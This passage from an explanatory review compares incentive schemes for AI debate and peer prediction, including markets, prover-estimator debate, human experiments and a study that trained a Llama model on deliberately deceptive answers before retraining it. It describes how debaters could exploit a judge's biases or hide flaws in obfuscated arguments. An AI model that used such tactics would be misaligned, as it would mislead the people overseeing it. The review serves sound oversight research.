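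## Theorems: debates settled by later forecasts or by a limited judge

The mechanisms above score reports that participants make without responding to one another. Debate depends on those responses, because an opponent's objections expose false claims. Several designs keep the exchange but change what determines the payments. Some use a belief that forms later in the exchange, and others use a judge with a much smaller task than weighing the whole debate.

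### A market that settles itself

An ordinary prediction market pays forecasters when the outcome becomes known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's own final forecast. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier forecast, combines them with its own finding and states a probability. After each forecast, the market stops with a small probability α. If a participant forecasts q, the forecast before it was q₀ and the final one is r, the participant receives

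r log₂ (q / q₀) + (1 − r) log₂ [(1 − q) / (1 − q₀)].

This is the logarithmic score with r in place of the truth, minus the previous forecast's score. A participant therefore earns money only by moving the market closer to its final forecast.

The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrives between their forecasts and the end. A designer who wants about 20 scored forecasts and five unscored ones would set α to 1/25, which gives each participant an 18% chance of the flat fee. Nobody knows when the market will stop, so even the last participant has a reason to forecast honestly.

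The proof in the earlier examples has even odds of being sound, and each checker is right 80% of the time. A participant that finds the proof sound therefore believes it is sound with probability 0.8. If one more checker follows and makes the final forecast, it will also find the proof sound with probability 0.68 and forecast 0.94. Otherwise, it will find a flaw and forecast 0.5. The average final forecast is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8, which matches the participant's own belief.

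This average doesn't by itself make honesty the best choice, because the participant's forecast also affects where the successor ends. If the participant pretends to have found a flaw and says 0.2, a trusting successor ends at 0.5 or 0.06, for an average of 0.36. The participant then earns −0.040 bits for lying, compared with 0.278 for telling the truth. If the successor couldn't see the forecast, it would end at 0.8 or 0.2. The participant would then expect an average of 0.61 and would do best to report that instead of 0.8.

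### When a lie confirms itself

A successor with no finding of its own repeats the last forecast. If a participant forecasts 0.2, such a successor leaves the market at 0.2, and the participant earns 0.278 bits, the same as it would have earned by forecasting 0.8.

With uneven odds, the lie can pay more. Suppose the market stands at 90% and a checker finds the proof sound, which raises its belief to 97%. If it had found a flaw, its belief would have fallen to 69%. The next table shows what it expects to earn, depending on how many new findings the final forecaster has:

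| New findings behind the final forecast | Honest forecast of 97% | False forecast of 69% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 bits | 0.237 bits |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.058 | −0.049 |

If there are no new findings, the payment depends only on how far the participant moves the market, so the participant earns most by making whichever claim would move it furthest. Srinivasan and colleagues give a more extreme case. A participant starts from a probability of 0.5 and may find either very weak evidence against a claim, which lowers the probability to 0.49, or strong evidence for it, which raises the probability to 0.99. If it finds the weak evidence and its successor knows almost nothing, it earns close to zero for honestly reporting 0.49 and about 0.92 bits for claiming 0.99.

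Under their theorem, honest forecasting is a strict equilibrium if enough informative findings separate each scored participant from the final forecaster. The theorem assumes a common prior and findings that are independent of one another given the truth. The number of findings needed depends on how reliable they are. In the example that starts at 90%, one new finding is enough to make honesty better if checkers are right 80% of the time, but six are needed if they are right 60% of the time.

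The market has other equilibria too. Participants may all swap "yes" and "no", or all repeat one forecast whatever they find, in which case only the first can earn anything. A shared convention such as the word count is less attractive here than under the earlier mechanisms, where each participant could earn 1 bit. Payments within one market add up to a single comparison between the opening forecast and the last scored one, so starting from even odds the whole group can earn at most 1 bit. The designer needs to score everyone against the same final forecast. If each participant's score depended on the forecast a fixed, even number of places later, participants could alternate between 0 and 1 and earn unlimited amounts.

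The designer has to trust that later forecasters know things the earlier ones don't, though no judge has to decide whether the proof is sound. If the forecasters are copies of one model and share its mistakes, adding more of them helps little, and the market settles on the shared mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a designer could place any trusted participants at the end of the market. That would strengthen the incentive but also bring back something very close to a judge.

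### Predicting what a person will come to believe

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a market in which a person's belief replaces the outcome. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model, the predictor, estimates what a person will think about a question after hearing the arguments. A second model, the adversary, then writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that estimate. The predictor revises its estimate, and the two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing. The person reads the arguments and states a belief, which becomes the predictor's training target. After training, the designer discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer questions.

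The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event it bets on. Suppose a "yes" share costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the answer is "yes". An argument that would move the person's belief to 0.9 makes this share worth $0.90, a 50% return. An argument that would move the belief to 0.3 makes a "no" share, which costs $0.40, worth $0.70, a 75% return. The trader profits whenever some argument could still change the person's mind. A price that has stopped moving is therefore an estimate of what the person would believe after hearing every persuasive argument on either side.

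This still requires trust in the judge, but at a different point. If a false argument convinces the person and no reply can undo the effect, the predictor should predict the false belief, just as a debater rewarded for forecasting a verdict should forecast the judge's errors. Hubinger accepts that the process may settle on a belief that false arguments support better than true ones. He argues that it is still at least as good as debate in this respect, because the person hears every potentially convincing position instead of only two. He also suggests letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings, which he hopes will lead it to expose its earlier lies.

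One commenter objected that market making requires more of the person than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. In the complexity terms of the original debate proposal, market making would reach only NP, while debate reaches PSPACE. To sum the earlier list of 1,024 numbers two at a time, the person would have to check 1,023 additions, because they have no reason to believe the adversary's claims about partial sums.

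Hubinger replied that the arguments could quote the predictor itself. Suppose the person accepts only two kinds of argument. For a list of one number, the argument states the number. For a longer list, it gives the predictor's own totals for the two halves and adds them. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, the only argument the person will accept gives the correct total, so the predictor does best by stating that total from the start. By induction, this holds for lists of any length, and the person checks one addition.

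The commenter answered that this relies on the person trusting the predictor about sums they can't check. For instance, the adversary might support "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that answer by quoting the first. A person would notice this circular argument with such small numbers, but might miss it in long equations. Small errors also accumulate. If each of the 1,023 additions had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the total would be right only about 36% of the time. Hubinger agreed that the person must always break a question into smaller ones, and thought this should be possible, at least in theory, for questions a computer can answer. The commenter doubted that people could do it in practice, and another participant pointed out that outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is simpler.

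They also disagreed about whether the predictor would settle on a stable prediction. Suppose a person estimates how many of a large number of coins landed heads by counting the heads they have seen and adding half of the unseen coins. Each coin the adversary reveals moves the estimate by 0.5. If the predictor gave the true count from the start and never changed it, the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary earns more by revealing coins only some of the time, which keeps the predictor uncertain. Hubinger answered that the adversary must be myopic, meaning that it considers only its reward for the current argument and ignores how its habits influence the predictor. He proposed additional checks during training to make it myopic, but said it was still quite unknown whether they would work.

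Some questions would also take a person far longer to settle than any discussion in the training data lasted. A commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. The important arguments took centuries to appear, and a predictor trained on shorter discussions has no examples of where such a long process ends.

### Prover and estimator

Other designs accept that the judge is limited and try to reduce what it has to do. They start from the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a large argument contains a hidden flaw. This problem defeated the rules of Barnes and colleagues. An earlier protocol from 2024 avoids it by making the debaters write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part works, which gives up most of the efficiency of debate.

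Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate but give the two sides different jobs. One debater, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the steps in simplified form:

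1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or correct.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the steps repeat.

In each round, the judge decides whether the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims fit its earlier probability for the claim they support. If they don't fit, and the prover named the direction of the error correctly, the prover wins rᵏ in round k, where r is a fixed number greater than 2. If the prover named a direction and was wrong, it loses rᵏ. If it called the estimate correct, it neither wins nor loses. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether one small claim is true. The estimator's payoff is always the negative of the prover's.

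Suppose the prover truthfully claims that a program works, and the estimator dishonestly puts the probability at 20%. The prover says that is too low and offers three independent tests, any two of which would establish the claim. If the estimator admits that each test is 90% likely to succeed, the claim's probability should be about 97%, not 20%, so the prover wins the round. To stay consistent, the estimator has to put each test at about 29%. The prover then picks a test and says its estimate is also too low. Eventually the estimator either gives an honest probability or reaches a claim small enough for the judge to check. Each later round is worth more than all the earlier ones together. With r = 3, for example, the fourth round is worth 81 and the first three add up to 39.

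A prover might write one enormous function that probably contains bugs, without either side knowing where they are. In the original debate game, the opponent had to find a bug. In this game, the estimator can give low probabilities to the claims that the parts work, and the prover loses its advantage because it can't tell which of these probabilities is wrong, or in which direction. The proof constructs suitable estimates by repeatedly playing the prover against itself and adjusting the probabilities until the prover can't predict their errors. This takes computation comparable to the prover's. A lying prover then earns close to zero on average, while an honest one with a suitable argument earns a positive amount.

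### Stability and what it excludes

A suitable argument has to be stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't overturn the main claim. For a correct proof with 100 necessary steps, the estimator might assign 99% to each step and 0% to the whole proof. These probabilities are consistent, because they fit a case where exactly one step is wrong and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. An error of one percentage point per step is enough to reverse the conclusion, so a truthful prover can show only a small error at any step.

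By contrast, a claim might hold as long as most of 99 pieces of evidence do. If each piece is 99% likely to hold, the expected number of failures is about one, so the chance of 50 or more failures is at most 2%, however the failures are related. To deny the claim, an estimator has to be badly wrong about many individual pieces, and the prover can choose one of them.

The original theorem contained an error that came from its definition of stability, which used the probability of each subclaim conditional on the answers to others. A July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone, as in the two examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability affects only how useful the protocol is. A prover with an unstable argument loses on average whether the argument is true or false, so instability can prevent a correct answer from winning but doesn't help a false one.

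Stability also affects the rewards. If an argument tolerates errors of up to five percentage points, r must be at least 20. In a debate of five rounds, the last round is then worth at least 160,000 times as much as the first. The theorem allows this, but rewards that vary this much would be difficult to train on.

Beth Barnes, who led the work that found obfuscated arguments, praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem. Her original problem was to tell a certain kind of honest argument apart from dishonest ones that look the same. The protocol rejects both, and she said it doesn't solve her original examples. She also thought the stability condition was strong, since it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including an ordinary proof. She called the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 revision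 keeps it, though the summary says the protocol mitigates the problem.

Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why the result wasn't a bigger advance, given that obfuscation could no longer help false answers win and could only prevent true ones from winning. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem as she understood it, and Irving agreed. Irving and Brown-Cohen had already said they didn't know whether most questions have stable arguments.

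Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because there is usually a short, stable argument behind anything a debater knows. She doubted that such an argument exists in some cases, such as when a model has learned to translate a language but can't explain its translations. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where to look for a flaw. Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters would see the proof.

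Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Their proof uses a majority vote much like the one in the example. Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell. Peer prediction makes the same assumption of independence about checkers' errors.

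Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes debaters with similar abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that the estimator might be allowed to see the prover's reasoning. If the prover is much stronger, the guarantee fails. Charlie Steiner asked about a judge with a consistent bias, such as finding cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit the bias. Irving agreed that such a bias could spoil the result even if the debaters played perfectly, because it would affect the judgements the debate is supposed to summarise. He was particularly concerned about debates over AI safety research, where people like to believe that a new scheme will work.

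### Checking a subclaim at random

The prover-estimator guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so a prover might still lie successfully on a few. It also requires the estimator to adapt to the particular prover it faces, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes both limitations for the same class of stable arguments.

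In its protocol, the first debater again breaks the claim into subclaims, but it also says which of them are true. A rule that everyone accepts in advance then determines from these answers whether the main claim is true. For example, the rule might be that a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers in a field support it. If the second debater finds that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the rule, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person checks one small claim.

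Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption. If the assumption is unsupported, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are false. A randomly chosen one is therefore false with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. The protocol rejects an argument that claims only 50 supporting papers, because a single false answer could decide the outcome and a random check might catch it only one time in 50.

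The argument's sensitivity is the reciprocal of this worst-case chance, about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. For a proof with n necessary steps it is n, so long proofs remain excluded here too. If the designer allows a sensitivity of up to ρ and the debate goes through d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever the first debater does. A truthful debater with an acceptable argument wins whatever its opponent does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy in the sense used earlier for the determinant score, and this holds on every question separately. The second debater needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

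With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the chance of catching a lie in one run may be as low as 1 in 1,024, so the designer has to repeat the debate about 3,070 times to catch a lie with 95% probability. This is still far less work than checking the whole argument, which would have about 9.5 billion small claims at the bottom if each claim had 99 subclaims. The same paper proves that when every level is this sensitive, any protocol that can ask the person questions but can't look inside their reasoning needs at least roughly 1,000 judgements.

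These results treat the person's answer to each small claim as correct by definition, and they depend heavily on that assumption when lies surface so rarely. Suppose the person misjudges 1% of small claims at random. Over 3,070 runs, an honest debater would lose about 31 times, and a liar caught at the minimum rate would lose about 34 times. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large, so the designer couldn't tell the liar from the honest debater. The person's error rate needs to be well below the rate at which the debate exposes lies, a much stricter requirement than 99% accuracy. Asking the same person again wouldn't help if the mistakes came from a bias.

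### Winning with true claims

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey studied this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), using a simplified model they call feature debate. The state of the world is a list of features, and the debaters take turns revealing some of them to the judge. They can choose which features to reveal but can't misreport them. Even in this model, a debater may have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall.

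Suppose the question is whether minimum wage rises have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. There have been 40 rises, 32 with one result and 8 with the other, and the judge starts with even odds on which result is more common. If each debater presents four true examples, the judge sees four on each side and learns nothing. If the debater on the wrong side then presents a fifth, and the judge treats the nine examples as a random sample of the 40 rises, the judge becomes 87.5% confident in the wrong answer, even though every statement it heard is true. In a longer debate, the wrong side runs out after eight examples, and the judge can tell which result is more common once the other side presents more.

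For some questions, only a complete debate helps. Suppose the judge has to say whether the number of features with some property is odd or even, and each feature is equally likely to have the property or lack it. The judge's belief stays at 50% until it has seen the last feature, so a debater can avoid losing just by using up the available turns on the other features.

A judge who understands that the debaters choose their examples can do much better. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study what rule such a judge should announce. In their version of the minimum-wage example, a politician asks two economists for four supporting cases each and checks that every case supports the side that submitted it. Both sides can find four, so the politician learns nothing from the cases themselves. But the side with 32 supporting cases can choose its four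 in 35,960 ways, while the side with 8 can choose in only 70 ways.

One way for the politician to measure this difference in flexibility is to put all possible sets of four cases in a random order, announce the order, and declare whoever submits the higher-ranked set the winner. Each economist then submits the highest-ranked set available to them, without needing to know what the other could submit. The wrong side wins only if it has the highest-ranked set of all those available to either side, which has a probability of 70/(70 + 35,960), or about 0.2%.

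If each economist also knows what the other can cite, the politician can reduce the error further. The rule randomly marks about one in 220 sets for each economist and favours whoever submits a marked set. If both do, a table of coin flips published in advance decides the result. The stronger side will have about 160 marked sets and the weaker side usually none. If the weaker side has one or two, the stronger side can almost always find a set that beats them all. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

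The judge in this design only has to verify each piece of evidence and follow a rule that it has announced, without weighing arguments. In practice the rule would be an enormous table, with a row and a column for every set of four historical periods. With 200 periods, there are about 65 million such sets. Finding a good rule is also hard in general. Even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

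The accuracy also depends on whether the side the judge wants to favour has more verifiable arguments. In the minimum-wage example it did by definition, because the question was which kind of case is more common. On other questions, the truth may depend on one decisive observation, while a common misconception has dozens of accurate but irrelevant facts in its favour. The same rule would then choose the misconception just as reliably.

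### What each design needs from its judge

| Design | Who settles the payments | What that party has to do | When it rewards or accepts the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-resolving market (Srinivasan and colleagues) | The final forecaster | Bring enough findings that earlier participants lack | Later forecasters know little or share the same mistakes |
| Market making (*AI safety via market making*) | A person whose belief the model predicts | Reach the right belief after hearing every persuasive argument | A false argument convinces the person and no reply undoes it |
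| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | A judge | Check in each round that probabilities fit together, then check one small claim | The judge has a bias that the prover can exploit, or the prover is much stronger than the estimator |
| Random subclaims (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*) | A judge | Accept a sound rule for combining subclaims, then check one small claim in each of many runs | The judge's errors are as common as the lies that the debate exposes |
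| Announced winner rule (Heckett and Conitzer) | A judge | Verify every piece of evidence and keep to the announced rule | The false side has more verifiable arguments |

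## Experiments with people

The theorems assume participants who can work out their best reply to everyone else. Experiments that paid people under these rules had mixed results. People who played repeatedly for a peer-prediction payment mostly stopped telling the truth, but people became more honest after researchers assured them that honesty pays.

### Candy and a clown

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. The main study had 1,988 players, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The players imagined they were children at a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child receives one candy in secret and tells a clown which kind it was. The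 clown can't check, so he pays each child based on its own claim and the other children's claims.

The payment rules came from Jurca and Faltings' generalisation of Miller and colleagues' mechanism. Players saw the payment table and passed a quiz on the game. They stayed in the same group throughout and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims on screen. They earned $1 plus their average payment per round. A comparison group played alone for a flat payment.

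| Payment rule | Players and rounds | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all always make the same claim | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one peer, with more for M&M's | 3 players, 20 rounds | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | All claimed M&M's in about 46% of games; all honest in about 5% |
| Agreement with one peer, with equal pay | 3 players, 20 rounds | $0.98 | $1.50 | All claimed gummy bears in 36%; all honest in under 4% |
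| Depends on all peers; identical claims are not an equilibrium | 4 players, 20 rounds | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group became honest |
| Depends on all peers; identical claims pay little | 4 players, 30 rounds | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group became honest |
| Flat payment | 1 player, 20 rounds | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under either agreement rule, one player who always says "gummy bears" is enough to end honest reporting in a group of three. A player holding M&M's then expects a randomly chosen peer to say "gummy bears" about 71% of the time, and earns more by saying it too. When both candies paid the same, groups drifted towards saying "gummy bears", the slightly more common candy (55%). An exit survey showed that players did this deliberately.

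The two four-player rules were meant to make the uninformative equilibria unattractive. Groups stopped settling on a single claim, but they didn't become honest. Under the rule where identical claims were not an equilibrium, more than half the players answered almost at random. Under the rule where identical claims paid only $0.15, players averaged $0.57, more than the $0.50 they would have earned by being honest. That rule paid $1.50 to a player who said "M&M's" when exactly two of the other three did, so a group could profit from being nearly unanimous.

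The comparison favours the flat payment in some ways. Those players couldn't see anyone else's claims, so they had nobody to coordinate with. As Kong and colleagues note, telling the truth also took little effort, since players only had to repeat what they had received. A flat payment gives nobody a reason to spend an hour checking a proof. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do better when honesty takes effort, and that future experiments should reshuffle the groups every round. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that experiments have given conflicting results on whether people's choice of equilibrium is a problem in practice, but calls the evidence that it is a problem compelling.

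### Recognising things that don't exist

The most favourable results are for the Bayesian Truth Serum. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, gave people lists of names and terms and asked which ones they recognised. Without telling them, the researchers had made up a third of the items. Any claim to recognise a made-up item was false, whether through dishonesty or carelessness.

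In one experiment, 133 people at two universities judged 72 items. The researchers told the Truth Serum group that the scoring method rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it, and that the top third of scorers would receive $25. In the comparison group, a random third received $25. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

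In a second experiment, 117 students judged 60 items online. The Truth Serum group received 1.5 times the information score of each answer and saw the payment immediately, while the comparison group received a flat 25 cents per item. The bonus for claiming recognition was also 25 cents. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise:

| Experiment | Comparison group | Comparison group with bonus | Truth Serum | Truth Serum with bonus |
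|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 people, 72 items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| 117 people, 60 items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

Recognition of real items fell much less, from 58% to 57% in one experiment and to 54% in the other, so people weren't just saying "no" to everything. In another experiment by Weaver and Prelec, described by Lehmann, people who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77%. With the Truth Serum, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%.

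The score may not have caused all this. Lehmann calls telling people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the rule, the "intimidation method", and argues that most tests of the Truth Serum actually test this promise. In the experiment with 133 people, participants saw their score only at the end, so they couldn't have learned from it while answering. Frank and colleagues (2017) had people report coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for certain results. The promise reduced false reports, but showing people their scores along the way added little.

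Weaver and Prelec ran one test without the promise. They gave 27 people the same 60 items and showed them what each answer earned, but said nothing about honesty or how the payments worked. These people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier comparison group and 13% among those who had heard the explanation. False claims also became rarer as the survey went on. This is the clearest sign in their work that people can learn honesty from the score alone.

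However, those payments came from the Truth Serum group in the earlier experiment, whose answers were mostly honest, so nothing the 27 people did could change what a false claim earned. The score can favour lying when the rest of the group is dishonest. In the 133-person experiment, Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for people who received the bonus for claiming recognition but no Truth Serum. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, and denying recognition +0.08.

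The Truth Serum also had no effect on some mistakes. In the student experiment, 54% of the Truth Serum group claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% claimed to recognise a non-existent third *Sister Act* film. Weaver and Prelec think many of these people sincerely believed the items were real, in which case an incentive to report their beliefs truthfully wouldn't correct them.

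### Confessions that nobody can verify

*Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) anonymously surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about their own conduct. One group learned that the Truth Serum rewards truthful answers and received a link to Prelec's paper, and the other was only asked to answer. Since the survey was anonymous, the payments went to charity. The Truth Serum group admitted to a larger number of questionable practices, and the difference was larger for practices that respondents thought harder to defend.

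More admissions in the survey probably mean more honesty, because few people have a reason to confess to something they didn't do. But the survey also asked what share of psychologists who had used each practice would admit it. As Lehmann points out, this question assumes that some respondents will lie, while the Truth Serum makes honesty the best reply only if the others are honest. The promise may still have made respondents more honest, even though the theorem didn't support it.

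Other results are mixed. In a 2010 experiment by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The Truth Serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, about as much as warning students of the bias beforehand did. One study found that the promise changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

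The best evidence that an incentive of this kind can work when people know the rule comes from peer betting, in which participants bet on one another's answers. Lehmann reports that Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants had to decide which of two boxes was the true one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from it as evidence. Those paid by peer betting did more of this work than those on a flat payment, but less than those paid for being right. People who did the extra work predicted more accurately. Peer betting therefore motivated people to gather evidence, an effect the candy experiment couldn't test.

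### Combining answers is a different task

Some methods from this literature try to extract a better answer from reports people have already made. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the best-known one in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). As in the Bayesian Truth Serum, participants give an answer and predict the others' answers. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given more often than the group predicted.

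Suppose half of all proofs are flawed, and 90% of checkers call a sound proof sound, but 60% also call a flawed proof sound because the flaws are hard to spot. A majority vote would then pass every flawed proof. A checker who thinks a proof is sound forecasts that 78% of the others will call it sound, and one who finds a flaw forecasts 66%. For a flawed proof, the average forecast is about 73%. Only 60% of checkers call it sound, which is below the forecast, so the method selects "flawed" even though only 40% chose that answer.

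Prelec, Seung and McCoy found that this method was right more often than majority voting or voting weighted by confidence. Lehmann objects that stronger methods of combining forecasts exist, and that the individual participants did little better than chance. A later team reproduced the original findings, but in its own study the method didn't significantly beat those two kinds of voting.

Even a perfect record wouldn't show that the method is incentive compatible, because a method for combining reports takes them as given, while an incentive can change what people report. For example, in a large group whose members are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is almost always right. But if the designer pays participants for agreeing with the majority, and nearly all proofs are sound, a checker that finds a flaw does best to hide it, as it did when paid for agreeing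 with one peer. If everyone reasons like this, the vote contains no information. Participants can also honestly report the same mistaken belief, in which case no incentive to be honest will make the combined answer right.

Lehmann raises the same objection to tests on old forecasting data. One team used five peer-prediction scores, including Kong's determinant score, to rank people in past forecasting competitions. Keeping only the top 10% of forecasters slightly improved the combined forecasts in many of the datasets. This shows that the scores can pick out good forecasters after the fact, but those forecasters hadn't been trying to score well on them.

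Reciprocal scoring does set payments, but the evidence for it has a similar gap. Karger and colleagues introduced it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for forecasts whose outcome nobody will observe. It pays each group of participants more the closer their median forecast is to another group's. In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts. Some received a flat payment, some were paid based on the outcomes, and some were paid for predicting what a team of "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) would say. Lehmann reports that paying people to predict the superforecasters made them significantly more accurate than a flat payment did, and about as accurate as paying them based on the outcomes.

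However, the superforecasters were scored on real outcomes, so they had good reason to be accurate, and participants who predicted their answers were close to predicting the truth. In another study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how COVID-19 policies affected deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but there was no known answer to compare them with, and the teams could have agreed because they shared a mistake.

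### Most of the designs remain untested

Lehmann's May 2025 review covers more than 25 mechanisms and finds limited and generally weak evidence that they improve honesty. Its tables list no experimental evidence for Witkowski and Parkes's small-group version, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Kong's determinant score, or the source, target and expert design that Qiu and colleagues adapted for language models. The Peer Truth Serum slightly but significantly improved the data in a class where students graded one another and in a survey of online workers. Participants in both learned only the basic features of the rule.

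The self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues also hasn't been tested, but two experiments tried simpler markets that pay out at their own closing price. Lehmann doubts that such markets work, because the price isn't tied to anything outside the market. In one experiment, traders using play money estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have known that the two markets differed. The other experiment had only 78 participants across four kinds of market. The self-resolving ones did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

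A market on whether psychology studies would replicate also ended up paying out at its final prices, because the replications took too long. Its prices had correctly predicted the result in 75% of cases. This isn't evidence for self-resolution either, since the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

### From people to trained debaters

Lehmann blames the weak results mainly on complexity, because an incentive can't influence people who don't understand it. An AI debater in training doesn't need to understand the rule, because the rewards shape its behaviour even if no one has told it that honesty pays. Results that depend on promising people that honesty pays therefore provide little evidence about training, where a complex payment formula is much less of an obstacle.

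Some of the failures may not transfer to AI models either. *Belief Elicitation* examines a scoring rule that doesn't use peers and is designed to make honesty the best policy whatever a person's attitude to risk. When participants received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of people were consistently truthful. Similar confusion might explain the almost random answers under one of the four-player candy rules. A model would have far more than 20 rounds to learn which answers earn the most reward.

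This makes the results of the agreement rules more worrying for AI debate. Most people in the candy experiment were honest when lying earned them nothing extra, but the peer-prediction payments led many of them to stop being honest within a few minutes. A model that starts training with a tendency to be honest could lose it in the same way, and more thoroughly, if a shared convention earns more reward.

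The results may depend largely on whether the other reports can change during training. The 27 people who learned from unexplained scores faced fixed payments based on a mostly honest group, while the candy players influenced one another in every round. The two experiments also used different payment rules and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But debaters that train together and are scored against each other would influence one another as the candy players did. A designer could instead score them against a stored set of reports, which would prevent them from drifting together towards a convention. The designer would then have to trust that whoever made those reports was honest and knew enough to answer the questions.

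## Experiments with language models

Qiu and colleagues trained a language model on scores from a stored set of such answers. They took 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas from standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, science, law and reading comprehension. They reworded the multiple-choice questions to ask for a written answer and used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

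The researchers first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To get material for restoring its accuracy, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer the questions. Three answered normally, and the fourth was instructed to write false but extremely convincing answers. A filter then removed any remark that revealed the deception.

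The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller than the participants. The researchers used its probabilities to score each answer as a source, as described earlier. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

The retrained model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. It recovered less when Qiu and colleagues repeated the training with a model judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10, even with Mistral-7B as the judge, which is about 50 times larger than the expert. Peer-prediction training also raised the models' scores under a different expert, so the models learned more than the quirks of SmolLM-135M, the expert used in training.

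The comparison gave peer prediction one advantage. The judge saw one answer at a time, while the peer-prediction score compared each answer with three others, and most of the answers were honest. A judge that could read all four answers might have done better.

The training also put less optimisation pressure on the model than the theorem's setting does. Qiu and colleagues scored the stored answers once and never scored the model's new answers, so the model had no chance to discover answers that score well for the wrong reasons. They say the result suggests that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure, but a model that trains on fresh scores for many rounds would be under much more pressure. The researchers also left the expert untrained, which they considered safe because weak models tend not to be deceptive.

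The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the scores might also be useful for ranking models that had never trained on them. They tested this on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral-7B as the expert. The larger models tended to score higher.

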